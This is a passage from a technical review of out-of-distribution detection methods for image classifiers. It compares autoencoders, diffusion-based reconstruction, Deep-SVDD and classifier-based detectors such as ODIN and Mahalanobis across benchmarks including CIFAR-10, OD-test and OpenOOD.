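Bouman and Heskes then trained an image autoencoder with a two-number code on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points from across the code space into images and measured the autoencoder's error in reconstructing each one. One image that resembled no particular digit had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. In a network trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, against a training minimum of 1.61. The code had only two numbers, so these failures cannot be caused by a bottleneck wide enough for the network to copy everything, which is a common explanation.

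These images came from a deliberate search, so they show that blind spots exist but not how often real inputs fall into them. The autoencoder also compressed each image to two numbers, too few to reconstruct any real digit well, so it was easy to find images with lower error than any training image. Some low-error areas were harmless, such as one that corresponded to the digit 1 drawn at an unusual slant. The blind spots also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. Someone with only normal data therefore cannot be sure whether a particular autoencoder is safe, although Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching its code space for blind spots.

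### Simple images pass

Autoencoders also miss ordinary outliers. Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder on zeros and found that it copied some other digits more accurately than at least 48% of the test zeros. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) showed that an autoencoder trained on MNIST could copy plain black images, fragments of digits and characters from other alphabets. It failed to copy a picture of a shirt, so it had not learned to copy every image.

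Autoencoders can fail almost completely on photographs. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 3.2%, so the house numbers nearly always had a smaller reconstruction error than the CIFAR-10 images. When they trained on the house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 99.4%.

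Graham and colleagues attribute this to texture. House numbers have large smooth areas, which are easy to copy for an autoencoder that can handle the varied textures of CIFAR-10. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because it would lower the same autoencoder's AUROC on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, from 75.3% to 24.7%. Models that directly estimate the probability of an image often make the same mistake with house numbers.

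### Checking where the code lands

Denouden and colleagues' remedy was to check the code as well as the copy. In the diagonal example, the training points have averages between 1 and 10, so a code of 100 is plainly abnormal even though the copy is perfect. Their detector computes the Mahalanobis distance D_M from an input's code to the mean of the training codes and adds it to the reconstruction error:

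score(x) = α · D_M(code of x) + β · error(x)

The constants α and β put the two parts on the same scale and can be set using only normal images. Unlike the detector from Lee and colleagues, this one needs no labels, because it uses an autoencoder's code and a single mean.

The combined score improved detection for eight of the ten MNIST digits. The average FPR at 95% TPR fell from 41.8% to 30.8%, even though Denouden and colleagues had chosen the code size that worked best for reconstruction error on each digit. The rate fell from 72.3% to 41.3% for the digit 3 but rose from 27.2% to 65.6% for the digit 5, perhaps because the autoencoder for 5 had a code of only two numbers and many other digits had codes among those of the fives.

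This check misses outliers whose codes lie among the training codes. The blend of 0 and 1 is one example, because its code lies between the two groups and so close to their common mean. In Graham and colleagues' tests, adding the distance raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 3.2% to only 4.5%.

### Raising the error elsewhere

Yoon and colleagues changed the training instead. Their normalised autoencoder turns the reconstruction error into a probability density:

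p(x) = exp(−error(x) / T) / Ω

Here T is a constant, and Ω is the total of exp(−error(x) / T) over all possible inputs. Dividing by Ω makes the probabilities add up to 1, so any foreign input with a low error takes probability away from the training data. In the extreme case of the diagonal example, the linear autoencoder has zero error along an infinitely long line, so Ω is infinite and no valid density exists. Training on this objective would have to raise the error at points such as (100,100).

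Each training step lowers the reconstruction error on real images and raises it on images that the model itself generates. The model mostly generates images it assigns a high density, which are the ones it reconstructs well. If it can reconstruct an outlier well, it should eventually generate that image, and training will then make the reconstruction worse.

This works only if the generator finds the blind spots. A common shortcut is to start each search at a training image and take a few steps, but Yoon and colleagues showed that this never reaches a blind spot far from the data. Their version starts from images that the decoder can produce, because the autoencoder usually copies those well. An autoencoder trained this way rejected outliers that an ordinary one of the same design had copied, but every training step requires a slow search.

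### Rebuilding from noise

Diffusion models offer a way around the choice of bottleneck. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. To use one as a detector, Graham and colleagues add noise to the input and let the model clean it up:

x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

As the noise level t rises from 0 to 1,000, ᾱ_t falls from 1 to nearly 0. When there is little noise, most of the image survives and the model can copy almost anything. At the maximum level, nothing survives, so the model produces a new image like those it trained on. At intermediate levels, the model has to fill in the lost details from what it learned in training, which should change an outlier more than a normal image. The noise therefore acts as a bottleneck that the operator can widen or narrow without retraining.

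Their detector rebuilds each input from 100 noise levels and compares every copy with the original by the usual pixel error and by the difference between their deep features in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. It then expresses each of the 200 results in standard deviations from the average for normal images, and takes the mean.

The table gives AUROCs from Graham and colleagues' experiments, with the training data named first in each column. The single-level detector is their adaptation of an earlier method.

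| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | House numbers vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 3.2% | 75.3% | 42.1% | 99.4% |
| Autoencoder with Mahalanobis distance | 4.5% | 71.8% | 64.2% | 99.3% |
| Diffusion, one noise level, pixel error | 37.8% | 60.2% | 80.2% | 90.4% |
| Diffusion, 100 levels, pixel error | 40.2% | 70.3% | 86.3% | 97.3% |
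| Diffusion, 100 levels, feature error | 98.5% | 50.5% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Diffusion, 100 levels, both errors | 97.9% | 68.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The full detector did much better than the autoencoder on two of these pairs, but worse on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. The improvement on house numbers came from comparing images by AlexNet's features, which raised the AUROC to 98.5%. With pixel error alone, 100 noise levels gave 40.2%, still worse than chance. So although the detector doesn't use the classifier it protects, its success on this pair depends on features that another classifier learned from labelled photographs.

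*Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction* goes further in this direction.

*Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) introduced a method that adds noise to features from several layers of a network and rebuilds those features instead of the pixels.

The method is also slow, because rebuilding an image from 100 levels takes 5,050 runs of the network. Graham and colleagues could cut this to 1,225 runs and lose only about 0.6 points of AUROC on average, but they still consider the method better suited to medical scans, where a delay of minutes may be acceptable, than to self-driving cars.

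### Why better denoising does not help

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) showed that even an ideal denoiser can copy foreign inputs better than normal ones. Suppose the training data are half −1s and half 1s, and the foreign input is 0. After heavy noise is added, a value could have started as either −1 or 1, so the guess with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted average of the two, which is close to 0. The squared error is therefore about 1 for the normal inputs and almost 0 for the foreign one. The gap between Bouman and Heskes's two clouds produced a similar failure.

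The difference between the average error on foreign images and the average error on normal images has two parts. The first is how much harder the foreign images are to denoise than the normal ones when each kind has its own ideal denoiser. This part is negative if the foreign images are simpler. The second is the penalty for using a denoiser trained on the wrong data, which is never negative. Javid and colleagues estimated both parts for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers. The penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage house numbers had from being simple, so the models' error on them stayed lower than on normal images.

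DUO also measures how strongly the model's inner features respond to small changes in the noisy input. In the example with −1 and 1, a small change near 0 shifts the best guess towards −1 or 1, so the response is strongest where the error is misleadingly small. DUO combines the two measurements using settings chosen only on normal images.

Javid and colleagues compared detectors on 12 dataset pairs made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA and house numbers. DUO had an average AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 81.7% for Graham and colleagues' 2022 detector. Of four other diffusion detectors from 2025 and 2026, only EigenScore did better than the 2022 detector, with 83.8%. DUO was also faster, taking 0.28 seconds per image, while the 2022 detector took 3.62 and EigenScore took 9.48.

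Near-OOD data remain difficult. DUO reached 87.6% with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, but only 65.7% with the two swapped. Ren and colleagues had obtained 80.1% on the swapped task using the top probability of a classifier trained from scratch.

### One target for every normal image

Ruff and colleagues objected that autoencoders are trained for compression and detect outliers only as a by-product, so they designed Deep-SVDD to be trained directly for detection. It builds on Support Vector Data Description, an older method that applies a fixed transformation to the data and then finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of it. Deep-SVDD replaces the fixed transformation with a neural network φ trained to make the sphere small.

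The simpler of its two versions minimises the average squared distance between the network's outputs and a fixed centre c:

(1/n) · [‖φ(x_1) − c‖² + … + ‖φ(x_n) − c‖²] + (λ/2) · (sum of squared weights)

The second term is a standard penalty that keeps the weights small. After training, the outlier score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². The detector stores only the network and the centre, and it scores an image with a single run of the network.

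The other version allows for some outliers in the training data. It minimises the squared radius R² of the sphere, plus a charge for every training point outside it:

R² + (1/(νn)) · [sum of max(0, ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² − R²)] + (λ/2) · (sum of squared weights)

The setting ν, between 0 and 1, limits the share of training points outside the sphere. With 1,000 training images and ν = 0.1, shrinking R² by one unit lowers the loss by 1 but raises it by 1/100 for each point outside. Shrinking therefore reduces the loss until about 100 points are outside. The simpler version did slightly better in Ruff and colleagues' tests, where the training data contained no outliers.

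Ruff and colleagues first train an autoencoder on the normal images, then discard the decoder and initialize φ with the encoder's weights. They run training images through this network once, set c to the average output, and then keep c fixed.

### Collapse

The network can get an almost perfect training loss by mapping every input to c, but then all distances are zero and the detector cannot tell outliers from normal inputs. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse.

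A network with one weight and one bias term, φ(x) = wx + b, shows how this happens. Let the centre be 5 and the training inputs be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With w = 0 and b = 5, the output is 5 for every input, so the distance from the centre is always zero. Without the bias term, w = 0 gives an output of 0 and a squared distance of 25. The best weight is then close to 5, which maps the training inputs near the centre and an input of 2 to about 10, far from it.

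Ruff and colleagues proved that there are three routes to collapse, and each leads to a rule for the design:

- If training can move the centre, it can set all weights to zero and place the centre at the resulting output. The centre must therefore stay fixed, away from the output of an all-zero network.
- If any hidden layer has a bias term, the network can produce c without using its input, as in the example. Deep-SVDD networks therefore have no bias terms.
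- If a unit's output has a nonzero upper or lower limit, as a sigmoid's does, large weights can hold it at that limit for all the training data. It then acts as a bias term, so Ruff and colleagues recommend ReLU and similar units.

These rules exclude many standard networks. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) instead proposed two extra penalty terms to prevent collapse. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* describes preventing collapse as a recurring question for this family of methods.

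*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that some variants reuse a network trained on a related task instead of learning all the features from normal data.

A network built within the rules can still lose information that matters. Suppose each input has two features, the first always close to 1 and the second widely spread. The network can map these inputs close to the centre by multiplying the first feature by 5 and ignoring the second. A foreign input such as (1, 1000) then scores as perfectly normal, much as (100,100) did for the autoencoder. The sphere can also fit the data poorly. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) found large empty areas inside a sphere learned by Deep-SVDD. A foreign input that lands in one of these areas is close to the centre even though no training image is nearby.

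### One class or ten

Ruff and colleagues trained Deep-SVDD on one MNIST digit or CIFAR-10 class at a time and used the other nine as outliers. Averaged over the ten digits, the simpler version of Deep-SVDD had an AUROC of 94.8%, and an autoencoder with the same encoder design had just under 90%. On CIFAR-10, Deep-SVDD averaged 64.8% and the autoencoder 59.4%. Kernel density estimation, an older method without a neural network, averaged 64.9% on CIFAR-10, so training a network for detection brought no overall gain on these photographs. With birds as the normal class, Deep-SVDD scored 50.8%, which is close to guessing.

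Protecting a ten-class classifier is a harder task because all ten classes are normal, so Deep-SVDD has to map frogs and trucks to the same point. In the two-class example used for the Mahalanobis detector, the class means were (0,0) and (10,0), so the classes differed only in the horizontal feature. The easiest way to bring both classes to one centre is to ignore that feature, but then an input at (30,0), which belongs to neither class, also maps to the centre and is missed. A more flexible network could map only the horizontal values 0 and 10 to the centre, but doing so wouldn't improve the training objective. The Mahalanobis detector avoids this conflict by keeping a separate mean for each class.

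Yi and Yoon (2020), in *Patch SVDD*, met the same difficulty within single images. They looked for defects in photographs of manufactured goods by applying Deep-SVDD to small patches, some showing the object and others the background. Pulling all patches towards one centre gave an AUROC of 70.3%. Pulling only neighbouring patches together raised it to 73.9%, but the features still formed a single cluster. Training the network to predict the relative position of two patches as well split the features into several clusters and raised the AUROC to 92.1%. That task also taught the network more about what the patches contained, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to having several clusters.

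When a detector uses several centres, class labels are an obvious way to assign inputs to them. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained an autoencoder whose code space has a separate compact region for each class. Their score combines the distances to the region centres with the reconstruction error. On near-OOD data for MNIST, its AUROC was 99.9%, the highest of the methods they compared. For CIFAR-10 it was 80.0%, against 90.5% for the nearest-neighbour detector on an ordinary classifier's features, and for CIFAR-100 it was 65.3% against 79.9%. The autoencoder also classified only 48.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary classifier. They suggest that, with many varied classes, classifying images and marking out the normal region in the same code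 space may interfere with each other.

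## What did the direct comparison find?

Song and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on the same out-of-distribution images. They concluded that detectors that use the classifier's deep features have "much lower FPR values in general" than the autoencoder and Deep-SVDD. Their results support this for photographs but not for every kind of image, and don't show how much of the advantage comes from the features.

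### Six detectors, six sets of images

Song and colleagues trained the classifier, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and about 36 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They later corrupted and attacked the OOD images, but the results below are for the unaltered ones.

Four of the OOD sets contain real pictures: the MNIST digits, ImageNet, VOC12 and Internet Photos. ImageNet and VOC12 are collections of labelled photographs. Members of the group had assembled Internet Photos earlier from Picsum, a website that serves random photographs. The other two sets are noise, with pixel values drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian) or evenly from the whole range (uniform). Song and colleagues used 1,000 images from each set, scaled them to CIFAR-10's image size, and made sure that their classes did not overlap with CIFAR-10's.

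Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure train the classifier to be unsure about a supplied set of outliers, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They add a term to the training objective that rewards high entropy on these outliers. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. With ten classes, it has a maximum of 2.30, when every class gets 10%, and is 0.50 when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each.

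The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR (the percentage of OOD images accepted) on each set. The last column gives the plain average.

| Detector | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet Photos | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 28.2 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 30.3 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 21 |
| Mahalanobis | 8.9 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 15.6 | 25.3 | 22.2 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13 |
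| Outlier Exposure | 18.5 | 23.4 | 31.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0 | 56.1 | 53.5 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34 |
| Deep-SVDD | 59.8 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 97.9 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 48 |

On VOC12, the Mahalanobis detector let through 108 of the 1,000 photographs and ODIN 178, while Deep-SVDD let through 516 and the autoencoder 561. On all three sets of photographs, even the worst classifier-based detector did better than both Deep-SVDD and the autoencoder. The gap was smallest on Internet Photos, where the Mahalanobis detector let through 76.5% and the autoencoder 93.6%.

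The averages depend on which sets are included. Noise makes up a third of each, although a deployed classifier will rarely receive an image of pure noise. On the three photographic sets alone, the classifier-based detectors average between 21% and 32%, while the autoencoder averages 68% and Deep-SVDD 69%. The gap is therefore wider than in the overall averages, and the autoencoder's advantage over Deep-SVDD nearly disappears.

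The autoencoder did best on MNIST, where it rejected every digit. It also rejected all the noise, as the Mahalanobis detector did, while ODIN accepted 12% to 13% of it. But Deep-SVDD accepted 59.8% of the digits, more than any other detector, so the autoencoder's success on MNIST does not extend to independent detectors in general.

The results on Internet Photos don't fit the claim about deep features well. The Mahalanobis detector, the only one of the six that measures distances between the classifier's features, accepted more than three quarters of these photographs, and Song and colleagues call it unusable there. The autoencoder and Deep-SVDD accepted close to 95%, which is the chance level. But ODIN, Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure, which all use the classifier's output probabilities, accepted only 14% to 30%. So the classifier was useful on this set mainly through its outputs.

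### A second network

Song and colleagues repeated the test with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The autoencoder and Deep-SVDD don't use the classifier, so their results stay the same.

| Detector (DenseNet) | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet Photos | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 6.0 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 41.5 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 27 |
| Mahalanobis | 23.0 | 10.9 | 8.3 | 73.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19 |
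| Network Agnostophobia | 39.3 | 28.6 | 25.8 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20 |
| Outlier Exposure | 21.7 | 32.1 | 36.6 | 32.3 | 99.5 | 85.7 | 51 |

All four classifier-based detectors again beat both independent ones on every set of photographs, but the results on noise and digits changed a lot between the two networks. Outlier Exposure had rejected all the noise with the Wide ResNet, but with the DenseNet it accepted nearly all the Gaussian noise and most of the uniform noise. Its average of 51% is worse than either independent detector's. Training on outliers makes a classifier unsure about images like those outliers, but doesn't guarantee that it will be unsure about noise.

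Liang and colleagues also tested ODIN with the same two architectures. With a Wide ResNet, they found an FPR of 23.4% on cropped TinyImageNet pictures and 25.5% on shrunken ones, close to the 24.7% that Song and colleagues found on ImageNet. With a DenseNet, they found 4.3% and 7.5%, far below Song and colleagues' 29.2%. In Liang and colleagues' tests, ODIN also rejected all the noise with both networks.

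Part of the explanation may be that Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each OOD set. Song and colleagues say they used OOD data for calibration but don't specify which images. Using one setting for all six sets would make ODIN's results worse but more realistic. Differences between the trained networks could also matter.

### Tiny-ImageNet

Song and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and tested ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on five OOD sets. Both rejected every MNIST digit but did badly on photographs. ODIN accepted 86.4% of VOC12 and 88.7% of Internet Photos, compared with 92.3% and 67.3% for the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN also accepted every noise image, while the Mahalanobis detector accepted none.

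On VOC12, both detectors scored within nine points of chance, so a trained classifier can be nearly useless for spotting out-of-distribution photographs. Song and colleagues did not test the autoencoder or Deep-SVDD on Tiny-ImageNet, so we don't know whether a detector independent of the classifier would do better or worse. We can't infer this from their CIFAR-10 results, because each would have to learn a new and more varied set of normal images, which might hurt them as well.

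### What the OOD examples were worth

The four classifier-based detectors used OOD examples, which the two independent ones lacked. Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure trained on such examples, so their results are the least informative about how well an ordinary classifier can detect OOD inputs. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector used them only for calibration, but that can also make a large difference.

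The comparison lacks a classifier-based detector that uses no OOD data. The obvious choice would have been the classifier's top probability. Liang and colleagues tested it on their Wide ResNet, where it accepted 38.9% of the cropped TinyImageNet pictures and 45.6% of the shrunken ones. On ImageNet, Song and colleagues' autoencoder accepted 53.5% and Deep-SVDD 58.6%. On these figures, the top probability would beat both by about 8 to 20 percentage points, compared with 29 to 34 for ODIN. This is only a rough guide, because the networks and images differed.

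Two other papers help separate the effect of calibration from that of the detectors themselves. Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector once on real OOD images and once on adversarial images, using the same DenseNet. *Generalized ODIN* reports results for both detectors on newly trained DenseNets, with settings chosen without any OOD images. ODIN's temperature is fixed at 1,000, all layers count equally in the Mahalanobis score, and the pixel change is set to the size that most raises the scores of normal images. The table shows the FPR at 95% TPR with CIFAR-10 as the training set.

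| Detector | Images used for tuning | TinyImageNet, shrunken | LSUN, shrunken | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | OOD | 7.6% | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| ODIN | Normal and adversarial | 12.9% | 7.1% | 29.5% |
| ODIN | Normal only | 48.1% | 40.8% | 51.3% |
| Mahalanobis | OOD | 5.0% | 2.8% | 9.2% |
| Mahalanobis | Normal and adversarial | 5.1% | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Mahalanobis | Normal only | 9.1% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

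Without foreign images for tuning, ODIN's FPR rose by about 37 to 41 points, while the Mahalanobis detector's rose by less than 6. Some of ODIN's increase probably comes from the new networks, because the top probability, which has no settings to tune, was also about ten points worse on them for TinyImageNet and LSUN.

In Song and colleagues' main comparison, the Mahalanobis detector led the independent detectors by 41 to 51 points on VOC12 and ImageNet. Calibration is unlikely to explain that lead if it adds only about 6 points. ODIN led by 29 to 38 points on the same sets, but calibration could explain most of its lead. On photographs like these, the evidence for deep features is therefore stronger than the evidence for ODIN's adjusted probabilities, which is the reverse of the result on Internet Photos.

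The Mahalanobis detector sometimes does much worse without OOD tuning, however. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and house numbers as OOD data, its FPR was 17.5% with tuning and 56.7% without.

### A very small autoencoder

Song and colleagues tested only one autoencoder and one version of Deep-SVDD, so their results may not hold for other autoencoders or other versions of Deep-SVDD. They took the autoencoder's architecture from *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), a defence against adversarial images.

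Meng and Chen's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 has three layers. Each layer computes a pixel's output from a three-by-three patch of the previous layer, so each pixel of the final output depends on only a seven-by-seven patch of the input image. The network has about 250 weights, compared with the Wide ResNet's 36 million. Its inner layers hold three numbers per pixel, as many as the image itself, so it has no bottleneck. It is trained to remove a little added noise.

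Such a network can learn how neighbouring pixels usually relate, but it cannot represent a frog or a truck. If Song and colleagues used this version, that would explain much of their result. In random noise, neighbouring pixels are unrelated, so the network copies the image poorly and the detector rejects it. Small patches of photographs from other datasets look much like those in CIFAR-10, so about half or more of these photographs get through. The detector may reject the digits because they are mostly pure black and white, values that the network's sigmoid output units approach but never quite reach.

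Meng and Chen wrote that they tuned the network to make sure it worked but made "no further effort to optimize" it. For CIFAR-10, they supplemented reconstruction error with two detectors that run both the image and its reconstruction through the protected classifier and compare the output probabilities. Song and colleagues' autoencoder detector doesn't use the classifier.

The 56.1% on VOC12 comes from one unusual autoencoder design, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of autoencoders. A larger autoencoder with a proper bottleneck might do better or worse. The autoencoder that Graham and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 almost always rated images of house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images.

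Deep-SVDD had a different disadvantage, because it had to map all ten CIFAR-10 classes close to a single point. The comparison fairly tests whether Deep-SVDD, as published, can protect a ten-class classifier, but it tests less well whether a detector must use the classifier to do so, since a version of Deep-SVDD with several centres could also run without it.

### Traces of resizing

The Mahalanobis detector accepted about 10% of the images in VOC12 and ImageNet but 76.5% of those in Internet Photos, although all three datasets contain ordinary photographs. One possible reason is how the images were scaled down.

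Shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels can leave traces, such as jagged edges, that a detector may pick up even if it has learned nothing about the objects shown. Zhang and colleagues excluded the shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN from their benchmark because such obvious traces make detection trivial. They credit this point to *CSI* (Tack and colleagues, 2020), which tests detectors on both the usual and corrected versions of the ImageNet and LSUN images.

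The Mahalanobis detector seems to be especially sensitive to how the test images are prepared. In the *Generalized ODIN* experiments, which used no OOD data for tuning, the detector trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 8.3% of LSUN scenes when they were shrunk and 35.8% when they were cropped to the same size. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the figures were 17.4% and 68.4%. ODIN's results on CIFAR-10 differed by only about four points, and it did slightly better on the cropped scenes.

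Cropping also changes what a picture shows, because a small patch of a bedroom may contain only wall, but that should make cropped scenes easier to detect. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between image sets and found that cropped pictures were generally further from CIFAR-100 than shrunken ones.

Song and colleagues scaled all their OOD images to CIFAR-10 size but do not describe the method. Picsum delivers photographs at whatever size the user requests, so Internet Photos may have been shrunk with different software from VOC12 and ImageNet. If so, the low FPRs on VOC12 and ImageNet might partly reflect traces of resizing that Internet Photos lacked. This is conjecture, but it fits the results in the table. The autoencoder, Deep-SVDD and the Mahalanobis detector, which can all respond to fine detail in the image, did far worse on Internet Photos than on the other two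 sets, while the three detectors based on output probabilities did not. Shrinking all three sets with the same software could test this explanation.

The results of Zhang and colleagues give another reason for suspicion. With the shrunken sets excluded, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of only 73.9% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, compared with 90.7% for the top probability.

### Could the gaps be chance?

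With 1,000 images per set, luck in the choice of images cannot explain the large gaps. The standard error of a measured share p is √(p(1 − p)/1000), which is at most 1.6 percentage points (at p = 0.5), so the 95% margin is at most about ±3 points. On VOC12, ODIN and Deep-SVDD differ by 34 points, with a margin of about ±4 if the two errors are independent. The autoencoder and Deep-SVDD differ by 4.5 points on the same set, which is too close to the margin to be worth interpreting.

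This calculation treats the trained networks as fixed, but retraining a network from a different random start would also change the results. Song and colleagues report only one figure for each combination of network and detector. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier three times, and the AUROC on near-OOD data had a standard deviation of 1.9 points for ODIN, 2.4 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.3 for the top probability. The FPR at 95% TPR may vary more than the AUROC, because it depends on where the lowest-scoring 5% of normal images fall.

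Switching from the Wide ResNet to the DenseNet is a harsher test than retraining because it changes the architecture as well as the random start. The switch changed no detector's FPR on VOC12 or ImageNet by more than 9 points. On those two sets, every classifier-based detector beat every independent one by at least 22 points with the Wide ResNet and at least 17 with the DenseNet.

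## Do other image benchmarks find the same gap?

Two other benchmarks, OD-test and OpenOOD, test both kinds of detector on the same images. *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) introduced OD-test. On photographs, the best classifier-based detectors beat the autoencoder in OD-test and Deep-SVDD in OpenOOD. Surprisingly, though, the Mahalanobis detector did badly in OpenOOD, and on one group of its test sets two newer detectors that don't rely on a classifier beat every detector that uses an ordinarily trained one.

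### Three datasets in each trial

Shafaei and colleagues designed OD-test so that detectors could not benefit from having seen the test outliers. Each trial uses three datasets. The detector learns what is normal from the first, sets its threshold and other settings using outliers from the second, and then has to separate the first from the third. For example, a trial might use CIFAR-10 as normal data, random noise for tuning and TinyImageNet for testing. Six datasets served as normal data, from MNIST digits to the 96-by-96-pixel photographs of STL-10, and every method was tested on the same 308 trials.

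An experiment by Shafaei and colleagues shows why the third dataset matters. They trained a network directly to distinguish normal images from outliers from the second dataset. It was almost perfect at this, but it averaged 68% accuracy on outliers from the third dataset, where guessing gives 50%.

OD-test measures accuracy on equal numbers of normal and OOD images. This is stricter than AUROC because a threshold tuned on one kind of outlier has to work on another. Suppose normal images score between 5 and 10, the tuning outliers between 0 and 1, and the test outliers between 3 and 4. A threshold of 2 separates the tuning data perfectly but accepts every test outlier as normal, so test accuracy is 50% although test AUROC is 100%.

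Only the classifier-based detectors used OOD examples in Song and colleagues' comparison, but in OD-test the autoencoder uses them too. Shafaei and colleagues used them to fit an unusual rule, which rejects an image when (e − μ)² exceeds a threshold, where e is the reconstruction error and μ is a central value. The rule can therefore reject images that the autoencoder reconstructs abnormally well, as well as those it reconstructs badly. In principle, it could detect the house numbers that Graham and colleagues' autoencoder missed.

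The autoencoder did well only on simple images. It was nearly perfect with MNIST as the normal data, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the images became more complex. ODIN consistently did best on high-dimensional images, though its average accuracy on them was below 80%. Both detectors were tuned on the same outliers and tested on outliers neither had seen, so ODIN's lead over the autoencoder can't come from an advantage in tuning. This removes one of the main doubts about Song and colleagues' result for ODIN.

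The comparison by Shafaei and colleagues provides little evidence about deep features, however, because ODIN uses the classifier's outputs and they tested neither the Mahalanobis detector nor Deep-SVDD. They also did not explore different autoencoder architectures, and suggest that better ones might improve the results.

They tested a simple rule that measures how far an input lies from its nearest training images, either in raw pixels or in the codes of an autoencoder. Raw pixels worked better, so the autoencoder's compression did not help expose outliers. Averaged over all trials, the distance to a single nearest neighbour in pixels even beat the classifier's top probability. The pixel method was strongest on small, simple images, and its accuracy quickly approached chance on larger photographs.

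The number of classes mattered more than image size. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images at the same size, but most detectors did clearly worse with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. The choice of classifier also mattered. The top probability and ODIN both worked better on average with VGG-16, an older network, than with ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 was the more accurate classifier on average.

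### Deep-SVDD in OpenOOD

For OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues tested 35 methods with shared code. They used either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the normal data. The near-OOD sets were TinyImageNet and the other CIFAR set, and the far-OOD sets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), textures and photographs of places. The table gives AUROCs for three detectors that don't use a classifier, followed by five that use a trained ResNet-18.

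| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-SVDD | 56.4% | 58.9% | 53.5% | 49.1% |
| CutPaste | 80.3% | 83.2% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| DRAEM | 77.3% | 83.3% | 72.7% | 85.4% |
| Top probability | 86.9% | 89.6% | 80.1% | 77.6% |
| ODIN | 77.5% | 81.9% | 79.8% | 78.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% | 70.1% |
| ViM | 88.0% | 92.7% | 74.9% | 82.4% |
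| k-nearest neighbours | 90.5% | 92.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |

On CIFAR-10, Deep-SVDD scores about 30 points below a baseline that uses the classifier's top probability. Song and colleagues did not include this baseline in their comparison. It needs no OOD examples, so calibration on such examples cannot explain the gap.

The nearest-neighbour detector does better still on CIFAR-10. Shafaei and colleagues applied a similar rule to pixels, and its performance approached chance on larger photographs. Here the rule measures distances between the classifier's features, and the detector is among the best in the table. The two benchmarks use different images and measures, but the features probably explain much of a difference this large.

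It is less clear whether the Deep-SVDD result applies to the method as Ruff and colleagues designed it. Their method trains its own network, but Yang and colleagues mark it in their results as one that works on an already trained network. They describe its score as the distance to a centroid in the features of the last layer before the output, but don't say which network produced those features. If the classifier produced them, this version of Deep-SVDD depended on the classifier. Yang and colleagues report no classification accuracy for it, which suggests they used a separate network.

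Deep-SVDD's results on MNIST are also suspiciously poor. With all ten digits as normal data, it had an AUROC of 55.0% on far-OOD images (textures and colour photographs). Separating photographs from handwritten digits is easy, and the autoencoder in OD-test was nearly perfect with MNIST as the normal data. Mapping ten digits to one centre makes the task harder for Deep-SVDD, but that hardly explains a score this close to guessing. The network may have collapsed in training. The 30-point gap is therefore good evidence against this implementation but weaker evidence against the method.

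### What happened to the Mahalanobis detector

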